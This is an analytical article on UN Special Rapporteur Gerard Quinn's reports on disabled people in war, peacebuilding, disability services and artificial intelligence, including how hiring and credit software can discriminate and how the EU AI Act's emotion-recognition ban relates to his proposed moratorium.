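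Outsiders cannot check these accounts, because the meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. Quinn calls the sample limited. The findings about the armed forces are stronger, because the officers were describing their own failings. They agreed that the law of war gives disabled civilians specific protection, but said that they had no training or procedures for providing it. The written replies included one exception, a Greek air force college that teaches the subject. Even the forces' civil-military relations branches had no contact with disability organisations. NATO's training materials, which many forces use, covered the special protection of women and children but did not mention disabled people.

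The officers blamed a lack of data about how many disabled people there were and where they lived. Quinn replied that no army counts the women in an area before deciding to protect them, because it can assume they are about half the population. It could likewise assume that at least 15 per cent of civilians are disabled, and more in places already at war. This is a good answer for training and warnings, where a rough figure is enough, but it is weaker for targeting, because some disabled people live together in institutions and a commander needs to know which buildings those are.

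Quinn asked armed forces to add disability to their rules of engagement and targeting exercises, and to record how many of the civilians they harm are disabled. He asked NATO and similar organisations to change their training materials, and asked the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities to consider a general comment on Article 11. Introducing the report to the General Assembly, he said that the rules protecting disabled civilians had long existed but remained largely dormant, according to the UN record of the meeting. He wrote that his aim was to make war kill fewer disabled people, and he was anxious not to seem to be designing a more inclusive kind of war.

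Most of the armed forces at the consultations said they were revising their manuals and training or planned to. They could use these revisions to act on the recommendations but were not committed to doing so. Lawyers took up the work sooner. Breitegger used testimony from the meetings to argue that soldiers may mistake a disabled person's behaviour for taking part in the fighting, and that training exercises should prepare them for this. His article appeared in an issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross* on disability in armed conflict, alongside Demeyere's *Interview with Gerard Quinn* (2022). In March 2023 Quinn and the ICRC held a further event on the report's recommendations.

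### Peacebuilding and a proposed Security Council agenda

The third report, A/78/174, is about how countries can include disabled people in making peace after a war. Quinn presented it in October 2023, days before he left the post. *Making peace* (2023), the version in simplified language, centres on "moral repair", which means telling the truth about what people did in the war, holding them responsible and preventing it from happening again. For this, disabled people have to be safe enough to testify, and they need a part in designing the new constitution and government.

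The people Quinn consulted said that peacebuilders tended to listen most to soldiers disabled in the war. Veterans of the winning army and former senior officers got more support than others, while people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities were often left out. Little money reached local disability organisations.

These findings cast some doubt on Quinn's suggestion in the first report that disability could be neutral ground where enemies meet, because it cuts across political and religious divisions. If the winners look after their own wounded first, disability can divide people along the same lines as the war. Quinn had offered little evidence for the suggestion and had asked for more research on it.

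Quinn recommended that the Security Council consider guidelines on disability in war and peacebuilding, and that the International Criminal Court consider guidelines on crimes against disabled people. He also recommended that the UN's Peacebuilding Fund pay for disability organisations to take part in peacebuilding. Governments that replied on 26 October 2023 were friendly. New Zealand's *Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* supported the emphasis on moral repair, and Australia (2023) acknowledged that peacebuilders had not systematically involved disabled women.

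In 2021 Quinn had mentioned a possible model, resolution 1325, in which the Security Council called in 2000 for women to take part in preventing and ending wars, as well as receiving protection in them. The resolution began the UN's women, peace and security agenda, and a similar agenda for young people followed in 2015. In November 2025 Hagrass called for one on disability in Global Observatory's *It Is Time for a Disability, Peace, and Security Agenda*, which quotes Quinn's remark that disabled people receive "no equivalent focus". She wants the Security Council and UN member states to commit to including disabled people in peace processes, protecting them from violence, making aid accessible and holding those who violate their rights to account.

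Her main evidence comes from Gaza, where she says that evacuation warnings failed to reach disabled people from the first day of the war. She describes a visually impaired advocate who received no warning in a form he could use and died in his home when bombs hit his neighbourhood. The case closely resembles the one that Durham and Quinn had imagined three years earlier. As examples of participation, she cites Colombia, where disability organisations helped carry out the peace accords, and local peace dialogues in South Sudan. Both examples show that disabled people can take part, but not yet that their participation makes peace last longer.

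Campaigners now speak of a disability, peace and security movement. Humanity United (2026) describes discussions around the seventh anniversary of resolution 2475, in June 2026, about how states were carrying it out.

### Disability services

Quinn's report to the Human Rights Council in March 2023, *Transformation of services for persons with disabilities* (2022), concerned the support that disabled people receive in ordinary life. According to Learning Disability Today's *UN expert calls on governments to transform services for people with disabilities*, he thought that traditional services focused on people's impairments and treated them as passive recipients of care, which kept them dependent. For example, an agency may send whichever carer is free to put a man to bed at eight o'clock because that suits its rota. Under the approach Quinn preferred, the man would choose his assistant and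 the hours, and could spend the evening with friends.

Quinn wanted governments to bring this about partly by shaping the market, according to Disability Insider's *UN expert urges ‘new philosophy’ to help persons with disabilities* (2023). Governments pay for many of these services, so they can decide what to buy and on what terms. According to a summary by the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, businesses had made large profits from disability services while the people using them often had no say in company policy. Quinn wanted companies to develop new services with disabled people.

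Disability organisations responded well to Quinn's proposals. Milan Šveřepa summarised the proposals in *Transformation of services for persons with disabilities* for Inclusion Europe, which represents people with intellectual disabilities and their families. Citizen Network's *UN Calls for Transformation of Services* (2023) called the report important. Service providers have more at stake, since some own the institutions that Quinn wanted to close and would have to retrain staff or give up buildings.

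The change would also affect care workers, who may have to work irregular hours, often for low pay, if users choose when they come. In an interview that August, *Disability rights threatened by bad working conditions for carers* (Global Issues, 2023), Quinn said the women who do most of this work are almost always severely disadvantaged and that this "cannot continue". If governments give disabled people more choice without paying for better jobs, much of the burden will fall on carers.

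## The report on artificial intelligence and disabled people's rights

Between his first and second reports on war, Quinn wrote a study of artificial intelligence (AI) for the Human Rights Council. The study (A/HRC/49/52) is dated 28 December 2021, and the Council debated it on 14 March 2022. Quinn had sent a questionnaire to governments, national human rights institutions, UN agencies, businesses, civil society groups and disabled people, and received 35 contributions. Other UN experts had already written about AI in relation to privacy, racism and extreme poverty, but he found little detailed work on what it meant for the world's roughly one billion disabled people, and he wanted to start a debate about this.

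Quinn put discrimination ahead of accessibility, the usual subject of discussions about technology and disability, because AI systems often make decisions about people who never use them. A bank's loan software may work perfectly with a blind person's screen reader and still give disabled customers lower scores. He pointed out that the Convention requires states to eliminate discrimination by private companies as well as public bodies, so governments have to regulate the firms that make and use these systems.

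Quinn describes AI as it was in 2021, mainly systems that find patterns in past records and use them to sort, score or recognise people. He does not discuss generative AI, which produces text and images. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months after the date of his report. His criticisms still apply wherever an employer or public agency scores people in this way, but they apply less to a chatbot that advises someone on a benefits claim.

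### How software can reject a disabled applicant

Quinn discusses hiring most often. Suppose an insurance company buys software to screen 1,000 job applicants. The developer trains it on the records of 400 employees whom managers rated as successful. Only four of them were disabled, because the company had rarely hired disabled people. The software gives high scores to applicants who resemble the 400 employees.

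A blind woman applies. She has done fewer internships than most of the 400 applicants, since few firms offered her one, and this lowers her score. She then takes an online test of 40 questions in 30 minutes. Her screen reader takes time to read each question aloud, so she answers only 28 and gets 27 right. A sighted applicant answers all 40 and gets 32 right. He ranks higher, although she made fewer mistakes, because the test partly measures the speed of her screen reader.

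The company interviews the top 50 applicants, and the software rejects the rest. If a recruiter had handled her application, a disabled applicant could have asked for extra time as a reasonable accommodation, and the company would have had to consider the request. Instead, the software rejects her before a person handles her application. She cannot easily claim that the company discriminated by refusing an accommodation, because nobody there knows that she needed one.

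Some employers also use software that scores video interviews for eye contact, facial expression and enthusiasm in the voice. Quinn warns that this software may misread autistic people, people who have had a stroke and people with Parkinson's disease. Developers rarely test it on disabled people.

The woman would also find it hard to challenge the decision. The rejection email gives no reason, and the developer treats the workings of its software as a trade secret. Even specialists may be unable to explain how a complex system reached a particular score. Data protection rules may also have led the company to delete the applicants' data or never record who was disabled. Quinn calls this a perverse consequence, since rules meant to protect the woman's privacy can leave her without the evidence she needs.

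Quinn thought employers should prepare for such applicants. They could offer other tests and give the results equal weight, or let a percentage of all candidates apply without going through the software. If only disabled people used the second route, choosing it would reveal a disability, so opening it to others could reduce the stigma. He based this on the idea that the duty of reasonable accommodation "may have an anticipatory dimension". This stretches the duty beyond the circumstances of one known person. Preparing alternatives for applicants who have not yet appeared is closer to accessibility, so accommodation and accessibility are harder to separate than he suggests.

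### Jobseekers and borrowers

Austria's public employment agency used a tool to score jobseekers' chances of finding work. The tool lowered disabled people's scores, and the agency gave them less support as a result. The Austrian Ombudsman told Quinn that the tool was out of use pending a decision by the Supreme Administrative Court.

In the Austrian case disability itself lowered the score, whereas the insurance company's software did not need any record that the applicant was blind. The Austrian prediction might have been accurate if employers were reluctant to hire disabled people. But when an agency gives people less help because employers have excluded them, it makes further exclusion more likely. More accurate data would not solve this problem, because the unfairness comes from how the agency uses the score.

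Quinn's example from banking was a research finding that some lending models treated the correct use of capital letters in an application as a sign that the borrower would repay. A man with dyslexia might leave out capitals even though he had paid every bill on time. Quinn wrote only that this practice "might contribute" to unfair credit scores, and he did not identify a borrower who had lost a loan because of it.

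Much of his evidence is of this kind. He explains convincingly how harm could happen, but he has few confirmed cases and found only a handful of formal complaints, official investigations or lawsuits. As with the complaints that he and Degener counted in 2002, the number may be small only because people could not use the procedures, which is plausible given the secrecy of AI systems. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how common the discrimination is.

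### Benefits and recommendations

Quinn also thought that AI could greatly benefit disabled people. It can plan a step-free route through a city, help a blind person navigate, and let someone control a computer with their eyes or voice. Speech-to-text software can help where sign language interpreters are scarce, and teaching software can adapt to each pupil's needs. Robots may help people live independently at home, although he warned that service providers could use them to replace human carers and leave people isolated.

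He also suggested using AI to find reasonable accommodations. The insurance company's software, for example, could detect that an applicant was using a screen reader and prompt a recruiter to offer more time. Quinn made the idea subject to the right to privacy, so the software would have to do this without disclosing a disability that the applicant wanted to keep private.

His strongest recommendation was that states consider a moratorium on the sale and use of the AI systems most likely to discriminate, until adequate safeguards were in place. He suggested that the moratorium might cover facial and emotion recognition, which states could postpone until they had completed a full audit with disabled people's organisations. He also wanted public bodies to buy only systems that comply with human rights. Governments and the UN buy a lot of software, so they could use their contracts to influence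 developers. He wrote that businesses should consult disabled people from the start of a project and hire disabled developers.

Quinn asked states and trade organisations to find a better balance between trade secrecy and equal treatment. Some trade agreements, including those between the United States, Mexico and Canada and between the UK and Japan, protect the confidentiality of digital products. Quinn based his argument on Article 30(3) of the Convention, under which intellectual property laws must not unreasonably keep disabled people from cultural materials. He argued that this principle extends beyond culture and cited the Marrakesh Treaty as a precedent. That treaty relaxed copyright so that organisations could make braille and audio editions of books.

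The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company that publishes its code loses the secret, while a braille edition discloses only what is already in print. A court or regulator could inspect the code in confidence, but Quinn did not work out such an arrangement. States also negotiated a separate treaty to relax copyright, which suggests they did not think Article 30(3) was enough on its own, even for books.

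Quinn asked the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities to consider writing a general comment on AI that would cover states' duty to regulate companies.

### Autonomous weapons

In a short passage on war, Quinn questioned whether fully autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters. He was particularly concerned that a weapon might treat an assistive device as a threat, for example by mistaking a crutch for a rifle. Facial or emotion recognition at a checkpoint might also misjudge a disabled person's reactions. Human Rights Watch has since examined how biased programming or training data could make autonomous weapons discriminate against disabled people and other groups.

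Quinn did not call for a ban on these weapons. He wrote that disabled people must be involved in developing, buying and deploying AI for situations of risk. This is an odd remedy for weapons, because it would involve disabled people in designing machines that kill. He was more careful on this point in his next report on war.

### Would better data be enough?

Many developers think they can remove bias by training a system on more representative data. Quinn replied that disability is harder to record than a characteristic such as age, because it is fluid and varies so much from person to person. He thought a fully representative data set would be "challenging, but not impossible", and that the difficulty was a reason to consult disabled people at the earliest stage of design. He also advised caution about proposed fixes for bias, because people need to understand how a system reaches decisions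 as well as what data it uses.

Quinn was probably too optimistic about the data. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a representative set of 50,000 records will contain about five people with it. Those five may differ in their skills, their equipment and the help they receive. A developer could collect more records from people with rare conditions, but those people would have to disclose sensitive information, and the records might still show how they performed in jobs without proper support.

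Consultation can reveal that a timed test disadvantages people who use screen readers, but it cannot cover every combination of impairment and circumstance. Reasonable accommodation handles this problem better, because an employer can ask one applicant what she needs without having data on thousands of people like her. But it only works if the applicant can reach someone with the authority to change the test.

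### The debate in the Human Rights Council

According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Artificial Intelligence*, most speakers welcomed the report in March 2022, but one regretted that its subject was so remote from the lives of the millions of people who lacked food and water, let alone digital technology.

In his closing remarks, Quinn said AI offered "unparalleled opportunities to leapfrog obstacles in development". He thought it could narrow the gap between town and country, help in humanitarian work and make government services more personal. He also asked designers to include disabled people from the start, to use the technology to find reasonable accommodations, and to balance intellectual property with the Convention, as UN Geneva reports.

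Quinn's remarks on development concern what AI might eventually do, and they do not explain why a poor country should spend money on it before clean water. His report gives a better answer in its discussion of the fingerprint and face scans that some governments use to establish who can receive public services. The World Bank had consulted disabled people in West Africa about such schemes. Even a woman who owns no phone can lose access to health care if a scanner does not recognise her. Quinn therefore wanted governments to provide another way to prove identity when the technology fails.

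The speaker was nevertheless right about the benefits. Three years later, the United Nations' *Leaving no one behind* (2025) reported that most disabled people still lacked some essential assistive technologies. Across 46 countries or areas, internet use was on average 11 percentage points lower among disabled people than among others. People without this access can be subject to AI decisions long before they can afford the tools that Quinn hoped would help them.

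### What the UN did with the report

The secretariat had prepared that paper for a round table on AI in June 2025, at the annual conference of states that have joined the Convention. In its *Conference of State Parties to the CRPD*, the European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations, called AI one of the meeting's main themes. The United Nations paper cites Quinn's report twice, once when naming him among the notable critics of AI and once on biased data. Its passages on privacy and health care also closely follow those in his report.

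The United Nations paper's recommendations differ in emphasis from Quinn's. The secretariat asked states to strengthen their laws against discrimination, but it gave more space to accessible design, research funding and subsidies for people who cannot afford assistive technology. It left out his most demanding proposal, a moratorium. The paper shows that officials had read Quinn and used his analysis, but not that he put AI on the agenda, since the subject was prominent almost everywhere by 2025.

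Quinn's wording also reached the Human Rights Council. In January 2025 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) summarised his findings and cited his report in *Rights of persons with disabilities and digital technologies and devices* (2025). The Council used almost the same summary in the preamble to its resolution of 30 March 2026, *The rights of persons with disabilities* (2026). The sentence just before that summary closely matches one in Quinn's report, with "digital technologies" in place of "artificial intelligence". The resolution lists four later reports by the Special Rapporteur but not Quinn's.

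This is good evidence that he influenced the text, directly or through OHCHR, but much weaker evidence that he changed what governments do. The borrowed sentences only describe the benefits and risks of AI, and the resolution does not bind states. The UN Human Rights Council encouraged independent oversight of AI in government systems, but its list of measures for states does not include a moratorium.

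By the end of August 2026, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities had not produced the general comment on AI that Quinn wanted. That month it adopted two general comments on Article 11, which covers war and other emergencies, and one on political participation (UN Geneva, *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary*, 2026). It also adopted guidelines on violence and on discrimination against disabled women and girls (International Disability Alliance, *The CRPD Committee made major progress on political participation*). In March it had chosen international cooperation as the subject of a further general comment (UN Geneva, *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session*, 2026).

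The committee has not explained why it passed over AI, but it works slowly and has little time. It was already preparing its guidance on emergencies in March 2023, according to its report to the United Nations General Assembly, and took more than three years to finish it. In 2026 the UN's shortage of money reduced the committee's meeting time to five weeks, according to a UN official cited in UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Opens Thirty-Fifth Session* (2026).

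### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

The closest thing to Quinn's moratorium is a ban in the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission, the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to hiring. An employer in the EU therefore may not use software to judge a candidate's emotions from her face or voice in a video interview.

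The ban is stricter than Quinn's proposal in one respect, because it does not end when an audit finds the technology safe. It is narrower in other respects, since it exempts medical and safety uses and covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not from written text. Shops may still use emotion recognition on their customers, but the Act classes such uses as high-risk, so developers must meet conditions on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Quinn had suggested postponing facial and emotion recognition in every setting, whereas the EU bans only some uses of facial recognition, including the untargeted collection of face images from the internet.

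According to the European Commission, amendments in 2026 also delayed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment until 2 December 2027. The rules will cover software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers. The insurance company could therefore keep its screening software, but the developer would have to reduce the risk of discriminatory results and make human oversight possible.

Quinn probably did not cause the ban. The European Commission had published its proposal for the Act before he finished his report, which cites it. The EU's data protection authorities had also called for a ban on emotion recognition in a joint opinion in 2021, with exceptions for purposes such as health. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the legislators cited the technology's poor scientific basis, its discriminatory results and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools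 and students. These reasons overlap with Quinn's concerns but are not specific to disability.

By early 2026, no authority had announced enforcement action over the Act's prohibited practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A job applicant rejected after an unlawful video assessment may not know that software evaluated her expression, in which case she has little reason to complain.
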